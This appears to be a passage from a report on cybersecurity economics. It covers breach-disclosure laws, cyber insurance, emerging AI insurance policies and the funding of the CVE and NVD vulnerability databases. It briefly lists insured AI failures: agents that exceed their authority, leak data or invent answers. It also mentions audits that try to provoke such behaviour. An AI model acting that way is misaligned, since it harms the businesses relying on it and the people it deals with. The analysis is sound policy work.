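Chance played a large part in the bill's passage. While it was before the legislature, hackers broke into a state data centre that held information about officials, including legislators, and the centre's managers took two months to tell them. The state Senate then passed the bill quickly and unanimously, according to *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019). Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the bill, recalled that a spelling error and an unrelated concern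 about digital signatures had also helped it along. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, use his account to argue that the timing of these laws was close to random. If states had passed them because local companies were becoming careless, a comparison between states would partly measure that carelessness rather than the effect of the laws.

No other state followed until 2005, when a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint drew national attention. Eight states adopted disclosure laws that year and 19 in 2006. Alabama and South Dakota were the last, in 2018. All the states based their laws on California's text, but the details differ. Some require a notice whenever an outsider has acquired the data, while others require one only if harm seems likely. When Romanosky and colleagues compared the laws, Florida could fine a company up to $500,000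 for failing to comply, while Arizona's limit was $10,000.

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) describes two main ways disclosure should make a company spend more on security. Customers who hear of a breach may take their business elsewhere, and people whose data leaked may sue. Either would increase *L*, the loss the company itself expects to bear in the Gordon–Loeb model, and so the amount worth spending to avoid it. The cost of the letters, call centres and free credit monitoring that follow a breach also adds to *L*.

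### Did customers leave?

In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs reported a breach at Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain. Attackers had entered its network with a supplier's login, installed a variant of the malware used against Target, and stolen 56 million card numbers over several months.

Hydari and colleagues obtained a large bank's records of debit-card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores in five states. The records covered 20 weeks, nine of them before news of the breach. Sales of paint and timber change with the seasons, so simply comparing sales before and after the news would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared how sales changed at the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main competitor, and at the other 114. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen further at the 188 stores, where customers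 had a nearby alternative.

They did not. The estimated difference was 0.00 when rounded to two decimal places, and using any cut-off from one to six miles changed the result little.

However, the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a relative fall of much more than 5% unlikely. But the study could not have detected a 1% fall, which over twelve months would have reduced sales by about $830 million, given Home Depot's revenue of about $83 billion that year. It would also miss any loss that all the stores shared equally, and it covers only one bank's cardholders at one company for eleven weeks after the news.

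Other evidence suggests that customers do react to breaches, but not for long. Hydari and colleagues cite research on a retailer that sold through several channels, only one of which was breached. Affected customers spent less in that channel and moved some of their purchases to another, but the effect faded. The clothing retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach it disclosed in 2007, but a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%.

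Customers may stay because news of a breach does little to help them choose a safer shop. A breach at Home Depot doesn't show whether Lowe's protects card numbers any better. This is the market-for-lemons problem again, and disclosure after a breach only partly corrects it. Home Depot warned investors about the costs of lawsuits and repairs but did not mention losing customers.

### Did lawsuits make a difference?

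Suing over a breach has been difficult. An American federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff can show an actual injury, and someone whose card number leaked but who lost no money may be unable to. Courts have dismissed many privacy cases for this reason.

Some state disclosure laws explicitly let customers sue. *Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) followed 4,622 organisations that had each reported at least one breach between 2005 and 2016. Where the law let customers sue, these organisations went on to report 0.054 fewer breaches a year, which the paper describes as a 50% reduction.

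That percentage is doubtful. It compares 0.054 with 0.108, which is a regression constant, not the average number of breaches. The average was 0.036 breaches per organisation a year, which cannot fall by 0.054. The organisations affected by the right to sue may already have had more breaches than average, but the paper gives no separate figure for them.

Counts of reported breaches are also an imperfect measure of security. A company that expects lawsuits has more reason to conceal a breach, so reports could fall because security improved or because companies hid more breaches.

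In either case, the threat of a lawsuit seems to have changed what companies did.

### How much security the laws bought

Managers may fear losing customers or being sued even if neither happens often, so it helps to look directly at what companies did about security. Murciano-Goroff studied web server software, which delivers a company's website to visitors. Hackers regularly find flaws in this software, and its makers release updates to fix them. Installing an update takes staff time and can break the website, so the age of a company's server software is a rough measure of how much effort the company puts into security.

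A web server usually sends its software's name and version to anyone who visits the site, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of websites, has kept this information. Murciano-Goroff used it to track the servers of 213,810 American companies between 2000 and 2018. Testing the California law required a comparison group with few Californian customers, so this part of the study included only local businesses, such as restaurants, grocers and nursing homes, and excluded the states bordering California. The main result comes from about 15,000 companies that used Apache, a free web server whose users had to install updates themselves.

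After the law, Californian companies ran software that was 1.8–2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. The average Apache server ran software about 19 months old, so the difference was roughly 10 to 15 days. Companies with more than 250 employees responded more, with software about 7–8% newer.

Companies with older software suffered more hacks, but the link is too weak for a 10- or 15-day difference in software age to matter much. The paper's estimate implies that software 2.8% newer is associated with about 0.5% lower odds of a successful hack.

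The study may still understate what the law achieved. A florist holds less sensitive data than a hospital or an online shop, so it has less reason to worry about disclosure. Updates are also only one part of security, and a company could neglect them while spending heavily on other parts. On the other hand, California was the only state to change its law in these years, so the result could partly reflect other things that happened to Californian companies. The law had no detectable effect among users of Microsoft's server, but those servers reveal only their major version, which hides most updates.

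*Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* uses a broader measure, searching the filings and press releases of listed American companies for words that indicate investment in cybersecurity. After the disclosure laws passed, this investment rose in states with stricter laws and at companies with a high risk of a breach, but not in states with weaker laws. The measure depends on what companies chose to announce, and companies under strict laws may talk more about their security without investing more in it.

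The same study found that once a disclosure law was in force, executives avoided larger losses by selling their own shares, mainly at companies that had not increased their investment. These executives probably knew their security was weak and expected the share price to fall when a breach became public.

The laws also seem to have encouraged some companies to develop new security technology. *Data Innovation Complementarity and Firm Growth* (Fedyk, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) compared patents at companies in states that adopted the laws early with patents at companies in states that adopted them late. At companies whose security inventors also worked on other products, security patents rose by up to five a year, counting heavily cited patents for more, and other patents rose too. At the remaining companies, the increase in security patents was small and statistically insignificant. Patents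 are a poor guide to ordinary security spending, since most companies file none in a typical year.

### Identity theft

Legislators cared about security spending mainly because they wanted less identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues compared complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, across all 50 states from 2002 to 2009. In the published paper, they estimated that disclosure laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. In a working-paper version, the estimate was 5.7%, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%.

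The reduction is surprisingly large for laws that had so little effect on web servers. The complaints cover all identity theft, and corporate breaches caused at most about 30% of the cases with a known source. If the laws reduced only the cases caused by corporate breaches, they would have had to prevent about a fifth of them.

Customers themselves could have prevented some of the thefts, for example by freezing their credit records after a notice, but few people seem to act on these notices. Fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by the ChoicePoint breach accepted the company's offer of free credit monitoring. The effect may be real, but it is unclear how much of it came from companies buying better security.

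Romanosky and colleagues also did not find that stricter laws worked better, which seems to contradict the two studies that did. This may partly be because "stricter" has a different meaning in each study.

| Study | What made a law stricter | Did stricter laws do more? |
|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | Notice whenever an outsider acquires data, coverage of all organisations, and a right to sue | No, identity theft fell no further |
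| Buckman and colleagues | A right to sue | Yes, organisations reported fewer later breaches |
| *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* | Enforcement by the state attorney general, a deadline, stated penalties and detailed notices | Yes, companies announced more security investment |

### What the encryption exemption did in hospitals

The exemption for encrypted data rewards companies for buying encryption specifically, which makes its effect easier to trace. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied hospitals because data showed which ones had adopted encryption and when.

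Hospitals that expect trouble are more likely to encrypt, so a simple comparison of hospitals with and without encryption could mislead. Miller and Tucker instead used differences between state laws. An exemption for encrypted data gives every hospital in the state a reason to encrypt, whatever its own risk. If encryption prevents publicised data losses, the hospitals that encrypted because of the law should have had fewer of them.

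Hospitals encrypted more in states with an exemption, but Miller and Tucker found no evidence that publicised data losses fell as a result. Losses from internal fraud and missing computer equipment increased.

This result is worse than it first appears. A hospital that loses an encrypted laptop often doesn't have to tell anyone, so the exemption alone should have reduced the count. Miller and Tucker note that encryption does not stop insiders and works only with careful data management. Staff may also have taken less care of laptops they believed were safe, though that is a guess.

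Encryption doesn't always spare an organisation from having to give notice. *Encryption – Not Always the "Silver Bullet"* (2010), by the law firm Mintz, describes an Illinois hospice that notified patients, the local media and the government after the theft of an encrypted laptop, although the federal rule on health data exempts encrypted data. The firm uses the case to stress staff training.

The hospital study counts publicised losses, so it does not show that encryption is useless. If a thief cannot read a stolen disk, the theft may do patients no harm even if the hospital reports it.

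### Why companies buy what the law exempts

Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a breach each year. A breach would cost its customers $10 million, and disclosing it would cost the company $3 million. The company could encrypt its data, which would exempt it from disclosure but prevent only a fifth of the customers' losses, because many attackers get in through an employee's account and see the data unencrypted. Or it could update its software faster, which would lower the chance of a breach to 2%.

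| | Annual cost | Expected saving for the company | Expected saving for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | $100,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Faster updates | $100,000 | $90,000 | $300,000 |

The company will buy encryption, even though faster updates would help its customers three times as much. Once it has encryption, it has even less reason to pay for the updates, because a breach no longer costs it anything. Real exemptions for encrypted data are often less generous than the one in this example, and many do not apply if the thief also obtained the key.

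The evidence fits this pattern. Hospitals bought encryption, which the laws rewarded. The California law did not mention server updates and barely affected them. The comparison is loose because the two studies cover different organisations and years. But Buckman and colleagues share the concern that a company may see little value in improving its security further once it qualifies for an exemption.

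*Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects* calls disclosure laws a major driver of data protection in American organisations, but argues that they should be part of a broader set of security rules. It also recommends a presumption in favour of telling people where a law requires notice only if harm is likely.

### Disclosure to investors and the government

More recent federal rules require disclosure to other audiences. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, issued guidance in 2011 and 2018 on disclosing cyber risks, and added a binding rule in July 2023. A listed company must now disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The attorney general can allow a delay to protect national security or public safety.

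The SEC rule has no exemption for encrypted data, and it covers incidents that expose no personal data at all, such as an attack that stops a factory. It relies on investors rather than customers to put pressure on the company. Investors may react only mildly. Romanosky and colleagues cite research that found share prices fell by only about 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and that the effect was short-lived.

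The rule also requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk, including whether they use outside assessors or consultants. It doesn't require them to hire any, but a company that has to answer publicly may prefer to say yes. If so, the rule could increase demand for assessors, much as the state exemptions increased demand for encryption.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022, covers sectors such as energy, water and health care. It requires organisations to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can use the reports to warn other organisations. Because the act shields the reports from public disclosure, they create little pressure from a company's customers or investors.

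The reporting duties begin only when a final CISA rule takes effect. The agency published a proposed rule in April 2024 and estimated it would cover about 316,000 organisations. In September 2025, a month before the statutory deadline, it postponed the final rule to May 2026.

### The four questions

The answers differ between the two purchases that researchers have studied most closely.

| | Encrypting customer data | Keeping web servers up to date |
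|---|---|---|
| Does the loss fall on the buyer? | Partly; disclosure adds costs for the company, but encryption can remove them | Partly; customers still bear much of the harm |
| Can others benefit without paying? | Yes, customers do | Yes, customers do |
| Can the buyer tell whether it works? | It can check that the data is encrypted, but not whether an insider will misuse it | It can check the version, but not how many attacks an update prevented |
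| Does anything require it? | Disclosure laws reward it without requiring it | Disclosure laws do neither, though card-network contracts may require it |

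## Cyber insurance and the first AI insurance policies

Insurers began selling policies to cover the new costs that breach-disclosure laws imposed on companies. An insurer loses money when a customer is hacked, so many officials once expected insurers to push companies to improve their security. Some researchers and start-ups now expect the same for AI.

### How a cyber policy works

A cyber policy pays some of a company's own costs after an incident and some claims that others bring against it. In the early years, lawsuits were often the largest direct cost. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detection and investigation, and $170,000 on notifying people. Policies now also cover regulators' investigations and ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's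 files and demand payment.

A company that wants a policy usually answers a long questionnaire about its security. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* lists twelve key controls, including tested backups, prompt patching, multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that watches computers for signs of an attack. Insurers sometimes refuse to cover a company that lacks particular controls. But according to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers base the premium on the company's revenue and industry.

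### Insurers as private regulators

How an insurer sets its premium affects whether a company improves its security. The company in the Gordon–Loeb example has a 20% chance of losing $10 million and can halve that chance by spending $500,000. An insurer covering the whole loss must charge at least $2 million before the company improves its security and $1 million afterwards. If the insurer lowers the premium by that $1 million, the company gains $500,000 by making the improvement. If it charges $1.5 million either way, improving security doesn't lower the company's premium, so the company has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

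In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would use their claims records to learn which controls worked, reward customers who adopted them, and update their requirements at each yearly renewal.

Insurers have promoted safety before. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) points out that fire insurers encouraged brick construction and car insurers paid for crash-safety ratings. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he did the research before he joined.

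He also argues that insurers can pay for public goods. An insurer that covers most of a neighbourhood benefits when one fireproof house protects the next. In the earlier example of 10,000 firms that share the same code, an insurer that bore the losses of 3,000 firms would save $1.5 million from the $1 million audit, so it could pay for the audit alone. An insurer that covered only 1,000 firms would save $500,000, which is less than the audit costs.

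### What cyber insurers did

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that the hope of 2012 failed. Many incidents went unreported, and attackers changed their methods, so one year's claims were a poor guide to the next year's. Questionnaires also missed important details. For example, a company could truthfully report using multi-factor authentication while leaving it off for some old accounts. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware claims surprised insurers, who raised premiums sharply.

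The best evidence on the other side is how insurers responded to those losses. Trout says they agreed on a few controls to require of customers, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, and now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. Such requirements can work even if premiums only roughly match risk, because insurers may refuse to cover a company that lacks the controls.

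Sources disagree about how much insurers can see of their customers' security. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says insurers never acquired tools to inspect it from the inside. Trout points to partnerships with cloud providers that already hold much of this information. Neither gives a figure for how many policies depend on such access.

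Insurance claims provide some evidence on whether the controls reduce incidents. Guy Carpenter (2023), a business of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, describes how the broker matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with its records of American claims. Marsh McLennan (2023) reports that companies that automatically applied secure settings to servers and operating systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident.

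Later estimates were smaller. Marsh McLennan's *Incident Response Planning Emerges as a Key Cybersecurity Control* (2025) links each additional 25% of computers with endpoint detection to a 10% lower chance of a breach, and phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication to a 9% lower chance than with other kinds.

These are correlations from a firm that sells insurance and security advice. As with certified merchants, careful companies might have had fewer incidents anyway, and some would have adopted the controls without an insurer's demand. A better test would compare similar companies whose insurers introduced the requirement at different times. Without such a test, the safest conclusion is that insurers helped spread a few controls but did little to reward other security measures.

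### Large insurers and AI exclusions

Most ordinary business policies neither include nor exclude AI, which the industry calls "silent" cover. AIUC estimated in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure was in such policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

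Insurers are preparing to remove this cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that the broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation could be enough to trigger it.

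CSIS also names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, Great American and Fairfax among the insurers that have filed exclusions. Hunton's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 exclusions filed in 49 states by mid-2026.

Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG says it adopts Verisk's forms automatically, and Hunton, a law firm that advises policyholders, describes the rollout so far as limited. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that Marsh has told insurers it will recommend that clients avoid those that impose AI exclusions.

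### What the new AI policies cover

AIUC combines a standard, an audit and an insurance policy. Its standard, AIUC-1, has about 50 requirements and is partly based on SOC 2, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). According to Fortune (2025), auditors then try to make a company's AI agent leak data, make up facts or act dangerously, and the premium depends on how safe the agent proves to be. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, bought a policy in February 2026 that covers data leaks and financial losses from answers the AI made up.

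This arrangement could give the auditor a better incentive than SOC 2 does, because a careless audit leads to claims. But established insurers back AIUC's policies, so the strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC itself pays.

Other sellers use different triggers and conditions.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Harm caused by AI agents | Up to $50m; audit against AIUC-1 |
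| Munich Re | An AI system performing below an agreed level | Up to $50m |
| Armilla | Poor performance, invented answers, regulatory violations | Up to $25m |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement, violations of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies developing or deploying their own generative models |
| Cowbell | Agents that exceed their authority, expose data or give unsafe answers | For small and medium-sized American firms, from January 2027 |

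The details of Cowbell's policy come from National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, and most of the other details come from CSIS. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, but warns that insurers may pay less under the actual contracts than public descriptions suggest.

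Some AI insurance policies have large gaps. Hunton found policies that cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. Read literally, that exclusion could rule out most large language models, since even their developers cannot fully explain them.

### Why large losses are hard to insure

Insurance works best when few customers have a loss in the same year. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI system. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year. More than 130 would be very unusual, so it needs about $130 million available.

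Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a defect will hit them all. The average annual loss is still $100 million, but the insurer needs $10 billion available in case the defect occurs. If investors want a 5% annual return for putting that money at risk, then before running costs the insurer has to charge each company about $57,000, compared with about $10,100 when the losses are independent.

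Many companies rely on the same few AI models. Cyber insurers already face a similar problem with shared operating systems and cloud providers, and have responded by limiting how much cover they sell and excluding some state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure.

Rare losses are also hard to price. A decade without a disaster is 90% likely if the annual chance of one is 1%, and 99% likely if it is 0.1%. Such a decade therefore barely helps insurers tell which chance is right, although the higher one calls for ten times the premium. Trout replies that insurers can model causes instead of waiting for claims. Early nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which was about the right order of magnitude, while a government report estimated one per 20,000.

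Some losses are too large for the insurance available. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025. Its competitor Anthropic is paying $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. The US government eventually agreed to back private insurers for nuclear accidents and terrorism.

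### The safety work insurers would pay for

An insurer benefits from safety work that reduces claims while the policy is in force. For an AI agent, this could include testing it before release, restricting which systems it can reach, requiring a person to approve large payments, and recording its actions. An insurer can check most of these measures, and they address losses that may be frequent enough for it to count. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that plans to monitor customers' agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk.

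Ordinary cyber controls may not be enough. Erin Kenneally claims in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that they did not help in 92% of AI incidents, though her company aims to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI. Insurers also need to know which tests predict claims. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that existing evaluations of AI models are unfit for setting premiums, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*.

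Insurers have much less reason to pay for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. This research may take years to produce results, competitors would benefit too, and the customer may have changed insurers by then. Policy limits weaken the incentive further. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same amount whether an accident causes $60 million or $60 billion of damage, so it gains nothing from research that would reduce the damage from the larger amount to the smaller.

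Trout proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by the AI developers it covers, which could monitor its members and fund shared research. He acknowledges that pooling does little to spread catastrophic losses. The benefit would be that developers have a financial reason to watch one another.

### Would stricter liability help?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurance will make AI safer. They expect that if legislators make AI developers liable for more harm, developers will buy insurance, and insurers who cannot judge safety will set premiums by company size and sector, as they did for cyber insurance. They would rather have regulators require incident reports, tests and audits before harm occurs.

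Trout thinks even crude premiums would help, because a developer would pay more as it deployed its systems more widely. He favours no-fault liability for certain catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Where they must prove it, an insurer may save more by hiring lawyers than by preventing accidents. In some cyber cases, insurers' lawyers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence against it.

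His main precedent is workers' compensation. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though other changes in factories may have contributed. Injuries were also common enough for insurers to learn from, so the precedent is more convincing for everyday failures of AI agents than for catastrophes.

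*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance like that required for nuclear power. CSIS objects that nuclear insurers cover about a hundred reactors in known places, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. The objection is weaker when applied to insuring developers, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

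Liability could at least move losses to the companies best placed to prevent them. OpenAI's standard terms generally limit its liability to a business customer to the previous twelve months' fees, except for intellectual-property claims. The customer can buy monitoring software but cannot retrain the model. A developer that bore more of the loss would have a reason to pay for safer training as well, at least up to the amount it could afford to lose.

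### The four questions

| | Controls that cyber insurers require | Testing and monitoring AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Does the loss fall on the buyer? | Partly, and insurance passes some of it on | Partly; contracts leave much of it with the company using the agent |
| Can others benefit without paying? | Yes, people whose data the company holds do | Yes, people the agent deals with do, but other companies must test their own agents |
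| Can the buyer tell whether it works? | Somewhat; companies with the controls have fewer incidents | It can count the failures found, but not yet how far testing reduces losses |
| Does anything require it? | The insurer, if the company wants a policy | Some AI insurers do, but silent cover usually comes without such conditions |

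## Vulnerability databases paid for by the US government

Cyber insurers and card networks expect companies to fix known software flaws promptly, which is only possible if somebody keeps track of the flaws. The US government has paid for much of this tracking since 1988. Companies that sell scanning and patching tools use the results for free.

### From the Morris worm to a shared list

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the internet. It got in by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common programs, including one that delivered email. It kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too slow to use. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, though this was little more than a guess.

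Within a couple of days, university researchers had worked out how to stop the worm, but they had trouble telling everyone else, partly because many sites had disconnected from the network. The Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who found a flaw could report it to the centre, which contacted the software's maker and published a warning.

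By the late 1990s several companies sold scanners that searched a network for known flaws, and each used its own names for them. A customer with two scanners could not easily tell whether they had found two flaws or the same one twice. In January 1999 David Mann and Steven Christey proposed a common list of flaws. They worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE published the list that September with 321 entries, under the name Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

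In 2005 the federal standards agency NIST opened the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies every CVE entry and adds details to it. NIST calls this "enriching" the entry.

### How a flaw gets from its finder to a scanner

CVE-2024-43573, for example, is the entry for a flaw in Microsoft Windows (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025).

Someone who finds a flaw like this usually tells the software's maker privately, so that the maker can prepare a fix before criminals hear of it. One of the hundreds of organisations authorised by MITRE then assigns the flaw a CVE number. These organisations include software companies, government agencies and firms that run reward programmes for finding flaws. Microsoft, for example, assigns the numbers for its own products.

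Microsoft released its fix in October 2024 and published the record, which describes the flaw and names the affected versions of Windows. The next step is for the NVD to add a severity score from 0 to 10 and a list of affected products in a format that software can read. Microsoft scored this flaw 6.5, which counts as medium, but attackers were already using it, so CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, added it to a separate catalogue of flaws known to be in use.

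A commercial scanner downloads all this and compares the product list with the software on each of a customer's computers. If it finds an affected version of Windows, it reports the CVE number and score, and the customer's staff look up the number and install the update.

Customers pay for scanners, often because they are required to. PCI DSS, for example, requires many merchants to have an approved company scan their systems every three months. A system generally fails if the scan finds a flaw with a score of 4.0 or more, and the scanning company normally takes that score from the NVD. The card networks' rules therefore bring in money for scanning companies but not for the NVD.

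### Why the list is free

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, compares CVE to the Dewey Decimal System that libraries use to arrange books. KrebsOnSecurity quotes her warning that without CVE, defenders would not know whether they were talking about the same problem. If 20 security tools each had their own names for flaws, matching results between every pair of tools would take 190 translation tables. With a shared list, each tool needs only one table to match its names to the list, for a total of 20.

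This makes charging for the list unusually costly. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a list that costs $1.5 million a year to run. While they all use it, the list is worth $10,000 a year to each of the 500 large organisations and $1,000 to each of the 500 small ones, or $5.5 million in total. Its value to each user falls in proportion to the share of organisations that leave.

A fee of $1,000 would keep everyone but raise only $1 million. At $3,000 the small organisations leave, and the list is then worth only $5,000 to each large one. The large ones still pay, and their fees cover the cost, but the total benefit falls from $5.5 million to $2.5 million. The organisations that stay bear most of that loss.

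Even if the operator charged only large organisations, it would struggle to keep CVE numbers from a company that refused to pay, because people use the numbers by repeating them in warnings, emails and reports. Each company would therefore be tempted to free-ride, as with the audit of shared code. While the government was paying, no company had to find out whether the others would contribute.

The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* reports that about 90% of the material in the CVE database comes from voluntary contributors. Over six months in 2025 the programme added nearly 23,500 records, and US taxpayers paid to create about 2,264 of them. Software makers have reasons to write records, since a clear number helps their customers find the right update and the maker gets to describe the flaw. They have much less reason to pay for the website, the shared rules and the dozen or so analysts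 who support the programme.

### The funding scare of April 2025

In a letter leaked on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE board that its government contract would expire the next day. MITRE said it would add no new entries after that. Security staff could still have looked up old flaws, but scanners would have had no shared number to identify new ones.

That evening CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months, to 16 March 2026. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* puts the contract at $57.8 million. CVE's annual cost is unclear, because the contract also covers related programmes and board members have asked for its terms without success. Even if all $57.8 million had gone on CVE in one year, it would have been 0.03% of Gartner's figure for global security spending in 2024.

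Before CISA announced the extension, several board members announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme. They had spent a year planning it because they thought a list the whole world relied on should not depend on one government. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has since launched its own system for identifying vulnerabilities, though it still takes part in CVE. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports talk of amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to ENISA's identifiers instead of CVE's. This would protect Europe from another funding scare in Washington, but a second set of identifiers would also bring back some of the confusion CVE was meant to end.

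VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, instead reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep assigning them if the programme faltered. It stayed with CVE numbers rather than using the scare to promote its own, because its customers needed the ones everybody else was using.

### CISA's case for keeping control

In September 2025, CISA responded to the calls for a new owner. Andersen, the agency's head of cybersecurity, argues in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that private bodies would put shareholder value ahead of national security. According to a planning document that CISA published at the same time, a software company should not control the list of flaws because it has to choose between telling users about a flaw and keeping quiet to protect its sales and reputation.

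The concern is reasonable, but it applies less to the CVE Foundation, which would be a charity without shareholders. Software companies might still influence it as donors. Board members who spoke anonymously to The Record also disputed that CISA had ever led the programme. They wanted the US government to keep supporting the programme alongside other governments and companies. The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, since both wanted the data to stay free and CISA's document mentioned looking for "diversified funding".

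The immediate danger passed in January 2026, when the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March". Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, told CSO Online that CVE used to compete for whatever was left over in CISA's budget and now appears to have protected funding. But the new contract, which one insider called "a mystery contract with a mystery number", is secret even from the board.

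A programme that exists only as a budget line is easier to cut than one that Congress has written into law. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role in the programme into the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning against rules that might stop the programme from adapting, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

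The proposal had not become law by early November 2026. The summaries of floor amendments in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* do not mention CVE. The House has passed its version of the bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not begun debating its own version, after a vote to begin debate failed in July. Congress could still add the proposal when it negotiates the final text.

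### More flaws than NIST can analyse

While the argument over CVE's funding went on, the NVD was falling behind. A backlog of unenriched entries built up from early 2024, and NIST never cleared it. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions grew faster.

About 18,000 entries appeared in 2020, and the programme expected a little over 45,000 in 2025, or two and a half times as many. That is growth of about 20% a year, well above the security market's 11% or so. NIST (2026) says that submissions rose by 263% over the same period, to more than three and a half times the 2020 figure, which looks too high. Unless NIST counts submissions differently from published entries, it may have reported the ratio as the increase.

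On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry. It now prioritizes those with the greatest potential for widespread harm, such as flaws that attackers are known to be using and flaws in critical software. The NVD still lists the rest but marks them "lowest priority", and users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular entry. NIST also set aside the whole backlog from before March 2026.

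Another change in the same notice may matter as much. NIST used to score the severity of every flaw itself, even when the organisation that submitted the flaw had already done so. To avoid duplicating work, it no longer does this routinely. But the submitter is often the company that made the software, and a low score makes its product look better and gives customers less reason to fix the flaw quickly. NIST's score was a check on this. Without it, the only score may come from the company whose product is being scored, which is a conflict of interest.

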